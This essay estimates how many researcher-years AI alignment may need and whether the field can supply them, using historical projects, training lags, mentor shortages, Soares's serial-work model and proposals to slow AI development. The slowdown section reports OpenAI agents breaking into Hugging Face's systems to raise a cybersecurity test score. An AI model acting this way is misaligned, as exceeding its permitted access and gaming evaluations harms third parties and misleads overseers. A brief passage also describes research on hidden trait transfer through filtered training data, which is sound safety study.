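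When the Manhattan Project began, most of the theoretical breakthroughs in nuclear physics were less than 25 years old, experiments had yet to confirm many basic concepts, and nobody foresaw how hard the engineering would be, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The project still succeeded, which is encouraging for alignment, another young field with unsettled basics.

But the Manhattan Project had advantages that alignment lacks. Its goal was concrete, and a test explosion would show whether the bomb worked, whereas an alignment method can pass every test people know how to run and still fail on a more capable system. The project also drew on many of the country's leading scientists and engineers, and on established companies such as DuPont, so it did not have to train a new profession from scratch. By February 1944, it had what Stine calls essentially a "blank check" from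 congressional leaders.

The Manhattan Project was originally estimated to cost $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but it actually cost $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946, about fifteen times as much. An estimate that alignment needs another 2,000 researcher-years would imply that the existing field could finish within three years. If that estimate were too low by the same factor, alignment would need 30,000 researcher-years, which would take the field more than twelve years at its present rate of growth.

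### Apollo, energy and biology

Apollo would not have fit into the short window. Congress agreed to fund it in 1961, and the first landing came eight years later, in July 1969, even with heavy funding and with rockets already flying when it began. At its peak it took 2.2% of federal spending, compared with 1% for the Manhattan Project, and it cost about $98 billion in 2008 dollars. Its engineers knew what success would look like and could test their equipment in flight before attempting a landing. Alignment researchers have not yet agreed on what success would look like or on a comparable way to test their work in advance.

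American research into new energy technology is a less encouraging comparison. After the oil crisis of 1973, the government spent $118 billion on it over 35 years, more than it spent on Apollo. From 1975 to 1980 the programme averaged $7 billion a year, the same as Apollo, so a lack of money cannot fully explain its weaker reputation. Stine points to its many, sometimes conflicting goals, and to the fact that new energy technology had to succeed commercially, whereas Apollo and the Manhattan Project made technology for the government.

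Alignment looks more like energy research in both respects, because researchers disagree about what would count as a solution and competing private companies would have to adopt whatever the researchers found. The field could therefore do many researcher-years of work without solving the problem.

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, is a more encouraging comparison. It set out to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. Biologists already had a method for reading DNA, and laboratories could divide the chromosomes among themselves. Parts of alignment, such as testing models for known faults, may become that routine, but nobody can yet divide the whole problem among researchers.

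The other comparison is with the growth of the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research in the United States. Congress doubled its budget between 1998 and 2003, an increase of about 15% a year, which is slower than the alignment field's 21%. Small fields can grow faster than large ones, so this does not make 21% implausible today, but it is another reason to doubt that alignment could sustain that rate for twenty years.

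### Working backwards from the requirement

None of these comparisons produces a number that a planner could rely on. The table therefore takes several possible requirements for the remaining work and shows what each would mean. The last column uses the formula for cumulative researcher-years from the previous section, assuming 600 people at the start and 21% annual growth. The requirements are illustrative, and the calculations treat all researchers as interchangeable.

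| Researcher-years required | Constant headcount, three years | Constant headcount, twenty years | Time needed by a growing field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 333 | 50 | about 1.5 years |
| 10,000 | 3,333 | 500 | about 7.5 years |
| 100,000 | 33,333 | 5,000 | about 18 years |

If alignment needs only another 1,000 researcher-years, the field is already large enough to finish in time, whether AGI is a few years or two decades away. The same is true of any requirement below what the field can supply in three years, which is about 2,400 researcher-years, or 3,100 counting from the end of 2026.

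Even twenty years would be too short if alignment takes more than about 139,000 researcher-years, assuming the field grows without interruption. If the field levels off at 10,000 people, the limit falls to 68,000–100,000 researcher-years.

For workloads between the two limits, where most of the moderate guesses fall, whether the field finishes in time depends on when AGI arrives. If alignment takes as much work as steam engine safety and the field has already done 3,000 researcher-years, 12,000–27,000 remain. A field growing at 21% a year would need eight to twelve years to do them. The essay's higher estimate is 50,000–100,000 researcher-years in total, with 10,000 already done. The remaining 40,000–90,000 would take about fourteen to eighteen years on the strict headcount, or less if the extra people the essay includes in its past total are also working now.

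The larger guesses call for more work than the field could finish in twenty years, even if it kept growing at its current rate without interruption. One guess, tens of thousands of people working for decades, implies 400,000 researcher-years, which would take the field 25 years. An effort on the scale of Apollo and the rocketry before it would take about 37. In either case, the field would need much faster growth, a great deal of help from AI, or more than twenty years.

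Even in the steam engine case, where alignment is fairly easy, the number of researchers needed depends heavily on the time available. To do the remaining 12,000–27,000 researcher-years of work in three years, the field would need 4,000–9,000 people from the first day, or roughly seven to fifteen times its 2025 headcount. Over twenty years, 600–1,350 people would be enough, and the analyst had already counted 600 in 2025.

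## How long it takes to train and absorb a new researcher

To reach 4,000 alignment researchers, the field would have to spend part of a three-year window training people, unless thousands were already trained and waiting for jobs. A newcomer usually gets interested in the problem, learns the technical skills, does a fellowship and finds a job. Some later run their own research and supervise others. Nobody seems to have followed a group of people through all of these stages, so estimates of how long they take have to come from programme timetables, career guides and individual histories.

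### From first interest to a fellowship

People can take years to go from being interested in AI safety to working on it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the model-testing organisation Apollo Research, received a copy of *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, in his first week at university in 2015. He studied computer science and machine learning to prepare, and started AI safety research in 2022. Ryan Kidd moved faster. Around 2020, during a physics doctorate, he began to expect that AGI would arrive soon, and by late 2022 he was helping to run MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers.

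Both histories come from *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. The grantmaker asked people already doing valuable work how they got there, so the essay has no histories of people who tried and gave up. One commenter on the essay reported often seeing people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved.

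The technical skills take months of full-time study. *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* gives a very rough estimate of 700–1,400 hours, which is 16–32 months at ten hours a week or about four to eight months at forty. The estimate comes from someone who was still hoping to become a research engineer, but it fits with what employers told MATS in 2024, which is that people hired from outside the field can need six months or more to catch up. But according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, strong software engineers could apply for some research jobs right away, even without a background in machine learning.

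A doctorate takes much longer. GabeM's *ML Safety Research Advice* gives three to four years in Britain and the EU, sometimes after a master's degree, and four to six in the United States. Most people who start one at the beginning of a three-year window would finish after it closed, though they could publish useful research along the way. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* recommends a fellowship over a degree, partly because degrees take so long. But 80,000 Hours thinks a place on a top machine-learning doctorate puts someone on track to lead research, and the field is shortest of research leaders.

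Fellowships are short, but the application process adds months. Applications for the next MATS programme closed on 6 September 2026, and MATS makes its offers by mid-November. The programme runs for twelve weeks, from 19 January to 10 April 2027 (MATS, 2026), so it ends seven months after the application deadline. An archived version of the MATS home page also lists a funded extension of six to twelve months, so a fellow who took the longest one could finish in April 2028. Applicants who miss a deadline now have a shorter wait for the next programme than they used to, because MATS has begun to run three a year (MATS, 2026).

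Fellows can do useful research before they finish. In one Anthropic fellowship project, fellows studied how a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. A model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Misalignment could spread the same way, even if the data is rigorously filtered. But fellows work under supervision, and the training lag ends only when a researcher can work independently.

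A twelve-week programme also shows little about how long training takes from scratch, because fellows do most of their training before they arrive. MATS said in 2024 that the skills usually take years to develop, so it looks for applicants who are "90 percent of the way there". The median fellow is 27. About 15% have a doctorate and 20% don't yet have a first degree, according to Kidd in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast.

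### From a fellowship to a job

Many more people now finish fellowships than the field seems able to hire. In April 2026, a reviewer of the published material on hiring expected 2,000–2,500 fellows to finish that year. Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet quite a few don't fill all their places. MATS is slightly less selective, with about 120 offers for about 2,200 applicants to its summer 2026 programme.

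If 80% of those 2,000–2,500 fellows stayed, they would add 1,600–2,000 people in one year to a field of about 600. At its usual growth rate, the field would gain only 126. Some of the gap must come from people who do more than one fellowship, which Kidd encourages, and from fellows who work on governance. But the whole gap is hard to explain unless many trained people fail to find research jobs.

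MATS says that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10% helped to found start-ups in the field. It now gives 75% for everyone who finished before 2026. The newest alumni have had less time to find work, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that retention is getting worse.

Other programmes may do worse. The reviewer noted that MATS is unusually prestigious and doubted that the true proportion across all fellowships was much above 80%. It could well be lower, particularly for short or remote programmes. Alumni surveys are also likely to overstate the success of the programmes that run them. An analysis of a late-2025 survey by MATS (2026) treats the results as an upper bound because the 123 respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful.

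"Working on AI safety" can also mean several things. In 2024 MATS followed up the 36 fellows who had taken an extension. Within five months, 61% were working full time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety work, but only 6% had joined a technical safety organisation. A third were doing independent research, 22% were doing doctorates and 17% had no job. Some of the 80% may still be in training, or working without a supervisor.

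Few of those who leave seem to go into making AI more powerful. Someone from MATS reported, in the discussion of the capacity-building essay, that eight MATS alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities.

These durations suggest that a strong programmer who goes straight into a fellowship and finds a job within five months takes about a year. Studying full-time first to learn the skills brings the total to between 16 and 20 months, and an extension or part-time study brings it to more than two years. Going through a doctorate takes about four to seven years. No source gives a typical time from first job to independent research, or from there to supervising others. Two years is therefore a reasonable lag to assume for a graduate from another technical subject, though it is more likely too short than too long.

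### The shortage of mentors

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders to find out why organisations weren't hiring more of these newcomers. The interviewees came from AI companies, safety organisations, think tanks, funders and government bodies, and most of the interviews concerned technical work. They said that organisations have too few senior people to supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so even a well-funded organisation cannot grow quickly.

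Employers respond by looking for people who can choose a research direction and start contributing at once, with hardly any supervision. Because a bad hire would take up scarce senior time, they rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust. A newcomer can get such a recommendation by working with a mentor on a fellowship, but the interviewees thought three months was often too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently or only did well under close supervision.

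MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and wrote up its impressions rather than counting answers, so it is unclear how widely the interviewees shared each view. It also has an interest in reporting a shortage, because it raises money to train researchers. But its main finding is not especially flattering to its work, since it implies that fellowships already produce more juniors than employers can take on. MATS heard that some large organisations were an exception, because they could supervise more people but could not get approval for the posts.

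MATS conducted 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024 to test the common claim that a lack of research leaders was holding the field back. It concluded that this was only partly true, mostly at medium-sized organisations. At the time, most employers mainly wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing line of research. Many asked for something like 50 of these people, ten managers to look after them, and one or two people with new ideas. Organisations with ten to thirty staff wanted managers most of all.

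In both sets of interviews, organisations said they need managers in order to grow. The later set puts more weight on research judgement. Most of the technical organisations in it expected people who can start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. The samples are so small that this change may mean little, and MATS has not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up.

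Kidd described the same limit in the podcast interview. He said fast-growing organisations ask whether an applicant is good enough to justify the extra management, and whether they could soon manage others. Some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and one on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18.

He also gave figures that are evidence against a hard limit. Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year, and FAR.AI, a non-profit, was doubling. Evidently, managers at organisations with enough money can take on many more people. But a team can triple by hiring from other safety organisations, which adds no one to the field, and a few teams growing this fast cannot take in two thousand fellows a year.

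### Recruiting people in mid-career

Some people conclude that recruitment is too slow to be worth much if AGI is near. One founder of a student AI safety club regrets much of the time they spent on it because their direct work had more impact, and suggests that organisers with short timelines consider building their own careers instead. In the discussion of the capacity-building essay, another person guessed that half of those who start studying or working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems as researchers. This person expected Top-Expert-Dominating AI in 2028 and would already put less effort into reaching complete beginners.

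Recruiters can also turn to experienced scientists, who already know how to choose a question, design an experiment and write up the result. To move into alignment, they may need only some machine learning and a grasp of the field's own problems. MATS says it welcomes technical researchers with no previous experience of machine learning. Kidd made such a move, taking two years to go from first expecting AGI soon to helping run a fellowship, though he spent part of that time finishing his doctorate and his new role was not in research.

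The published evidence on mid-career moves is mostly about jobs other than research. Participants quoted in *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought a senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist roles in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years or decades to develop. If the same is true of research, it would make sense to recruit people who already have the judgement and teach them about AI safety. But an alignment researcher needs to learn more about AI than an operations manager, and nobody has published a comparable estimate for scientists.

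People who learn quickly can still take a long time to get hired. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field, again mostly in non-research roles. One went through eight selection stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven reached a point where they felt they could not keep trying. The interviewers found most of these people through an earlier article on hiring problems, which may have attracted frustrated applicants, and did not separate those who had succeeded from those still looking. Still, eight months is more than a fifth of a three-year window, and an employer could shorten the selection process without training anyone.

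Kidd is less optimistic about turning outsiders into researchers. He has written that it takes a long time, that many drop out, and that it often requires an apprenticeship with one of a small group of mentors. Experienced scientists may need less of a mentor's time than students do, but probably still need some.

### What a two-year lag does to the totals

A calculation shows how much the lag matters. Suppose the field starts with 600 researchers and nobody in training, and recruits enough people for the total, including those in training, to grow by 21% a year. Each recruit trains for two years, does no useful research in that time and then works full time. Nobody leaves the field or drops out of training, and training takes up none of the existing researchers' time. These assumptions are illustrative, and some are clearly wrong.

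With N, g and T as in the earlier formula for total researcher-years, and L for the lag, N × (e^(gt) − 1) people have joined after t years, and each becomes useful L years after joining. Adding up their work from then until the end of the window gives:

recruits' researcher-years = N × [(e^(g(T − L)) − 1) ÷ g − (T − L)]

In a three-year window, only the 126 people who join in the first year become useful, and they do so gradually over the third year. They each do a little under six months of work on average, or about 61 researcher-years in total, while the existing 600 researchers supply 1,800. Over twenty years, the existing staff supply 12,000 researcher-years and the recruits about 83,000, for a total of 95,000.

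The table gives the recruits' contribution for other lags.

| Training lag | Recruits' researcher-years in 3 years | Recruits' researcher-years in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 630 | 127,000 |
| 6 months | 420 | 115,000 |
| 1 year | 260 | 103,000 |
| 2 years | 61 | 83,000 |
| 5 years | 0 | 43,000 |

A two-year lag removes about nine-tenths of what recruits could contribute in three years, but only about a third of what they could contribute in twenty. Cutting the lag to six months would multiply their three-year contribution by almost seven, though they would still supply less than a fifth of the total.

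The assumption that training takes none of the existing staff's time matters a great deal in the short window. Suppose each trainee takes up half a day of a researcher's week. Over three years, recruits would spend about 570 years in training between them, and supervising them would take 57 researcher-years, almost as much as the 61 they contribute. If each trainee needed a full day a week, the field would end up with less research than if it had recruited nobody. Over twenty years, half a day a week would add up to about 4,400 researcher-years, small compared with the 83,000 that recruits would contribute.

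Dropping out makes less difference. If a fifth of recruits never became researchers, the rest would contribute 49 researcher-years over three years and 67,000 over twenty.

The least realistic assumption is that nobody is in training at the start. If the field had already been recruiting at the same rate, about 280 people would be partway through training when the window opened. Over three years they would do about 540 researcher-years of work, far more than the people who joined later. The number of people finishing fellowships is several times higher than 280.

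Hiring those people would add more research over a short window than recruiting new ones. If organisations hired an extra 500 trained fellows on the first day, and all were ready to work, the fellows would supply 1,500 researcher-years in three years, not much less than the existing staff. One of the people behind MATS's 2024 interviews estimated that each new manager makes room for five to ten more researchers. On that estimate, the 500 fellows would need 50 to 100 new managers.

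### Latest useful entry dates

The lag also sets a date after which it is too late to enter the field. The next table shows the latest time someone could start and still do one year of useful work, leaving another year for developers to adopt the results. The three-year and twenty-year windows both start at the end of 2026.

| Training lag | Latest start if AGI arrives at the end of 2029 | Latest start if AGI arrives at the end of 2046 |
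|---|---|---|
| 6 months | mid-2027 | mid-2044 |
| 1 year | end of 2026 | end of 2043 |
| 2 years | end of 2025 | end of 2042 |
| 5 years | end of 2022 | end of 2039 |

If AGI is three years away, a graduate who needs two years of training is too late by this standard. Current alignment researchers can still help, as can people who have nearly finished training and experienced researchers or engineers who can move into the field within months. Fellows who finish in April 2027 and find a job by September would have about fifteen months before the end of 2028.

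There would also be no time to turn beginners into mentors. Hobbhahn took about eight years from first hearing of the problem to founding Apollo, and even Kidd's unusually quick route would take most of the available time. But organisations could get some of the help they need from outside the field. MATS found in 2024 that people with management skills were plentiful elsewhere, and that safety organisations often hired them successfully even if they knew little about AI safety. Kidd says Google has some people manage the research and others manage the staff. An outsider could take over much of the staff management within months, leaving senior researchers more time to manage research, although Kidd also says good managers with research experience are very hard to find.

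If AGI is twenty years away, the best people to recruit early are those likely to become mentors. Suppose someone enters the field today, becomes useful after two years, and after six starts training one newcomer a year who could not have entered otherwise. Each newcomer also takes two years to become useful, and none of them goes on to mentor. By the end of the twenty years, the mentor will have done 18 researcher-years of work and the newcomers 78. If the same person enters ten years later, they will have done 8 researcher-years and their newcomers 3.

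These numbers are invented, but delay would do harm under most plausible ones, because a mentor's contribution depends on how many years of newcomers follow them. A long window leaves time for a doctorate, which may be worth the extra years if it produces someone who can lead research. Planners who expect AGI in the 2040s could therefore sensibly start now to fund the slow training that a three-year plan would have to skip.

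## Work that more people cannot speed up

The calculations so far assume that twenty people working for one year get as much done as one person working for twenty. In 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a toy model in which that isn't true. In his model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year chunks that different people can work on at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 come in four chunks that each take 25 years, however many people help.

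Soares invented the numbers and says his actual view is more complicated. He used them to argue that if AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 years of the parallel work.

### The toy model in both windows

In three years, 180 researchers on the short chunks and four on the long ones would do 552 researcher-years of work without completing any piece.

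In twenty years, 45 people could each complete four five-year chunks, which would finish the parallel part. Four more people would get through 80 of the 100 serial years. The field would then have done 98% of the work but still not know how to align an AGI.

Hiring would not fix this. Forty people could finish everything in 25 years, with four on the long chunks and 36 on the short ones, but 40,000 people would also take 25 years. Twenty people would take 50. Extra people therefore bring the finish forward only until there are 40 of them. Ignoring rounding, the general rule is:

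years to finish = the larger of (researcher-years required ÷ headcount) and (length of the longest chunk)

The next table applies the rule to a requirement of 10,000 researcher-years, one of the illustrative figures used earlier, and varies the length of the longest chunk. The second column shows the headcount beyond which adding people would not finish the work sooner.

| Longest chunk | Largest useful headcount | Headcount to finish in three years | Headcount to finish in twenty years |
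|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10,000 | 3,333 | 500 |
| 3 years | 3,333 | 3,333 | 500 |
| 5 years | 2,000 | impossible | 500 |
| 10 years | 1,000 | impossible | 500 |
| 25 years | 400 | impossible | impossible |

If AGI is three years away, the research can finish in time only if its longest chunk takes no more than three years, or two if developers need a year to adopt the results. Someone planning for twenty years can ignore this limit unless a chunk takes most of a career.

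Soares also gave a messier version of the parallel part, in which 1,800 people work for ten years but only a tenth of them do the job correctly, and only half the time. Of their 18,000 person-years of work, 900 are useful, or 5%. At that rate, 40 productive people would require a field of 800, and the alignment field may have about 760 people at the end of 2026. On these invented numbers, the field is already almost as large as it can usefully be. Further growth might still help in a way the model leaves out, by making it more likely that the right four people are working on the long chunks.

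### Why conceptual work might be serial

Soares's rule of thumb is that alignment work is more parallel the closer it is to observing how current systems behave, and more serial the more it depends on a good theory. His clearest parallel example is "AI psychologizing", or studying what an artificial mind is thinking and how. If developers built comprehensible minds and good tools for looking inside them, a large number of people could divide this work, though he doubted that developers would get that far. His clearest serial example is finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals. He puts much of today's alignment research in between.

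Soares gives two reasons from the history of science why more people may not speed up some alignment work. Some advances seem to need one person to spend years rebuilding the basic ideas of a subject, as Einstein did for general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck did for algebraic geometry. Fields also tend to form around concepts that are slightly wrong. The next generation learns enough from those concepts to see the problem and is young enough to find another way to look at it. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years will not be enough, however many people join near the end. Even 25 years seems fast to Soares.

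These famous cases don't show that alignment is like them. Quantum physics, another of his examples, supports both sides. Physicists were confused about it for 25 years after 1900, but several of them, in constant contact, worked out most of the modern theory between 1925 and 1927.

Soares has also argued that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". Two researchers stack if they can solve a problem together sooner than either could alone. In his experience, promising researchers each frame alignment in their own way, so a second researcher starts a second project and does little to speed up the first.

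Someone who had worked in both academia and industry offered a less gloomy explanation. They guessed that two competent researchers interested in the same general topic have between a 1 in 200 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a frame and getting on well enough to make each other more productive. Ten newcomers form only 45 pairs, probably with no match among them. A field of 600 has about 180,000 pairs and would include between 180 and 900 matches. If the guess is roughly right, a larger field would produce more stacking, provided people could find their partners.

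### Doubts about the serial argument

The argument predates Soares's model. Yudkowsky (2013) made it in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, where "FAI" means friendly AI, roughly what people now call aligned AI. He thought that work on friendly AI relied more on mathematics and insight, while developers could cobble together an unfriendly AI from many separate parts. Economic growth would therefore help work on unfriendly AI more, and he said he would prefer unfriendly AI to arrive by default in 2055 rather than 2035.

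Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings, replied in the same discussion that the argument relied on a long list of claims that were very unlikely all to be true. One was that the outcome depends mainly on whether researchers have a theory of how to keep an AI's goals stable. Yudkowsky accepted that the claims about theory and insight were the weakest part, but still gave odds of between 2:1 and 4:1 that friendly AI involves insight-heavy problems that people cannot easily divide. Christiano seems to have kept his doubts, as an answer to the forum question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* cites a podcast interview in which he appears to reject the idea.

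Whether alignment is harder to divide among people than AI research matters less for headcount than it did for Yudkowsky's argument about growth. Even if both are equally easy to divide, alignment may include a task that takes more than three years however many people work on it. And if AI research includes such long tasks too, hiring more people to build AGI would not bring it much closer, which would make AGI within three years less likely.

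A reader of Soares's model objected that all his examples came from mathematics and theory, which are almost uniquely serial. Engineering is much easier to divide, as the speed of wartime technological progress, including the Manhattan Project, suggests. Someone defending Soares replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. Once somebody does, many engineers could help. The Manhattan Project also fits this reply, since physicists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, four years before Roosevelt gave final approval. A crash programme might therefore help only with the last part of alignment, after someone has worked out how to do it in principle.

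Another reader thought the model applied only if alignment needs a complete theory. Researchers might instead develop methods that work on the next generation of models, even if nobody can fully explain why, and update them as the models improve. The longest chunk would then be the time each update takes, perhaps a year or two, and extra people would help even if little time remained before AGI. The risk is that the methods fail on a much more capable system, as Hubinger fears.

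### Many independent attempts

If researchers can't speed each other up, a funder could still pay many of them to try separately. One proposal is to set up 100 or 1,000 teams of four (a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager) and to expect about 1% of the teams to succeed. That would take 400 or 4,000 people. If each team has an independent 1% chance, 100 teams have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and 1,000 teams are almost certain to.

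The weak point is the assumption that the teams' chances of success are independent. If the problem takes at least ten years, no team will solve it in three. Whether adding teams helps depends on whether a figure like Soares's 25 years is a minimum or an average.

Suppose it is an average, and a solution depends on one insight that a team is equally likely to have in any year. A single team then has an 11% chance of success in three years and a 55% chance in twenty. About seven teams together would have a 55% chance in three years, so adding people makes up for having less time at the same rate as in the simple division at the start.

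Suppose instead that a solution takes three insights in order, each needing 25 ÷ 3 (about 8.3) years on average. One team's chance of finding all three is lower, at 0.6% within three years and 43% within twenty. It would take about 94 separate teams to have a 43% chance that at least one finishes within three years.

If every team could use each insight as soon as another team had it, seven teams would be enough again. When researchers can build on one another's partial results, a moderately larger field can make up for a short window, but the field would have to be far larger if each researcher had to start from the beginning. Publishing partial results clearly may therefore help more than another round of hiring.

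A funder could also try to speed up each researcher who does serial work. Suggestions include paying other people to do their chores and giving them on-call tutors in higher mathematics and experts to answer their questions. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky, makes the same point about whole economies. As people become more productive, one researcher can do in sequence what would once have taken several, so growth should most help the projects that are hardest to divide. This is a good objection to using slow economic growth as a safety measure. Speeding up researchers offers less hope for a three-year window, because each would have to work more than eight times as fast to fit 25 years of work into three. Someone who now spends half the week on meetings and chores could at best double their speed by dropping them.

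### Diminishing returns to headcount

Economists usually describe the problem with a curve instead of chunks. They assume that extra researchers always help, but each one helps less than the one before:

progress per year = a × N^λ

Here N is the headcount, a is a constant, and λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. Doubling the headcount doubles the rate of progress at λ = 1, but raises it by only 41% at λ = 0.5. The usual explanation for a λ below 1 is that people duplicate each other's work. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a factory with twice the inputs can make twice as many goods, but a second copy of the same research paper is worth almost nothing.

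Over T years, a constant headcount makes progress of a × T × N^λ. A field that has three years instead of twenty must therefore be larger by this factor:

(20 ÷ 3)^(1/λ)

The table gives the result for three values of λ. The last column subtracts a year for adoption from each window, leaving two years in the shorter one and nineteen in the longer one.

| λ | Effect of doubling the headcount | Extra people needed for 3 years instead of 20 | Extra people needed for 2 years instead of 19 |
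|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times the progress | 6.7 times as many | 9.5 times as many |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 12.5 times as many | 20 times as many |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 44 times as many | 90 times as many |

If 500 people could finish the work in twenty years, finishing in three would take about 3,300 people at λ = 1, 6,300 at λ = 0.75 and 22,000 at λ = 0.5. The last figure is about twice Glass.ai's estimate of the total staff of four AI companies.

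Nobody knows which row applies to alignment. Studies of research productivity find that progress takes more effort over time, but they don't show how much of the increase comes from crowding. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues reported in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Those researchers may have been getting in each other's way, or the remaining improvements may have been harder to find. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, gives no value for λ, but he suggests having different-sized teams of AI agents work on one well-defined problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents start duplicating work. The experiment would have to separate crowding from the rising difficulty of the problem.

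Trammell mainly argues that the curve is wrong for very large numbers of people. On that curve, with any λ above zero, enough people can make progress as fast as you like. But no number of engineers, using today's tools, could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they have to make a change and test it before they know what to change next. Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at one time. The ceiling rises as the tools for dividing and recombining the work improve. An accurate simulator of the factory, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once.

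This brings the economists' version close to Soares's, but Trammell thinks a shortage of research effort has usually held technology back more than the ceiling has. If alignment is like most fields in this respect, it could still use many more people. The mix of people may matter too. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein could have, because the copies would all have had the same biases. On this view, researchers who frame a problem differently can help each other, which is the opposite of what Soares has seen in alignment.

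Adding people can even slow a project down in the short run. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim now known as Brooks's law. Newcomers take up the time of people who already understand the project, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Ten people form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling a team roughly quadruples the number of possible one-to-one conversations.

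The time lost to training is clearly a problem in alignment, where supervising beginners can take more research time than they give back in three years. The time lost to communication probably matters less, since most alignment groups are small and don't have to fit their work together as programmers do. A funder can limit communication time by starting new groups, but each new group needs someone who can lead it.

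### Slowing AI to gain research time

If the remaining work is serial, the remedy is more time, which in the long window mostly means starting early. If AGI arrives at the end of 2046, a ten-year chunk of work must begin by the end of 2035 to be ready a year beforehand, and a researcher who needs two years of training must enter the field by the end of 2033. The work may take very few people (four, in Soares's model), but they need secure funding for most of a career.

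If AGI is a few years away, the only way to make time for longer chunks of work is to delay it, and in 2026 people inside the AI companies began to call for a delay. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that companies might have to pace AI development so that society could prepare for its new abilities. Some OpenAI researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow down.

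Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the most specific claim about research time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that spending "an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, when he thought studying alignment on the models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now says researchers can learn a great deal from current models.

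On Soares's numbers, researchers would finish very little in the extra time. A three-year window with a year set aside for adoption leaves two years for research, and Amodei's proposal would make that three or four. Every chunk in the toy model takes at least five years. Even if adoption took no time, two extra years would bring the total to five, just enough to finish the parallel part if 180 productive people started on the first day. At Soares's 5% yield, that means hiring 3,600 people. The long chunks would still need another twenty years.

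But if the longest chunk takes three or four years, the same delay would make the difference between failure and success. Nobody knows how long it takes, so one way to value a delay is to assume a length between 1 and 32 years that is equally likely to fall within each doubling (1 to 2 years, 2 to 4, and so on). Going from 2 usable years to 4 then raises the chance of having enough time by 20 percentage points, while going from 19 to 21 raises it by about 3. Amodei's year or two would therefore be worth much more if AGI is near.

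The λ formula also makes a short delay look valuable. Going from two usable years to four would be worth as much as doubling the number of researchers if λ = 1, or quadrupling it if λ = 0.5. The more researchers get in each other's way, the better a delay looks compared with recruitment.

Amodei's optimism also depends on the kind of work he has in mind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* says he wants time for work that includes more testing of models and more interpretability, the study of what happens inside them. Much of this is close to observing current systems, which Soares considers easier to split among many researchers. So they could both be right about the work they describe. They disagree about whether observing current systems is enough, and about whether the years before 2023 were useful. Amodei thinks researchers then had nothing worth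 studying, while someone who believes some of the work comes in 25-year chunks would have wanted to start it as early as possible.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that slowing down for a year or two would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, even with the companies' plans to use AI for safety research. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he thinks such a long slowdown would probably need an international agreement.

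The measures now under discussion would gain much less than a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by three and a half to five months if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small. Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively if it continued throughout takeoff. Postponing one large training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly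 underestimates this delay.

These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they are far from a year or two. If alignment methods must be ready when AI takes over AI research, the longer waiting period gives researchers two more months. That might let a team finish an experiment or test a method on one more model, but it would hardly change which of Soares's chunks researchers could finish.

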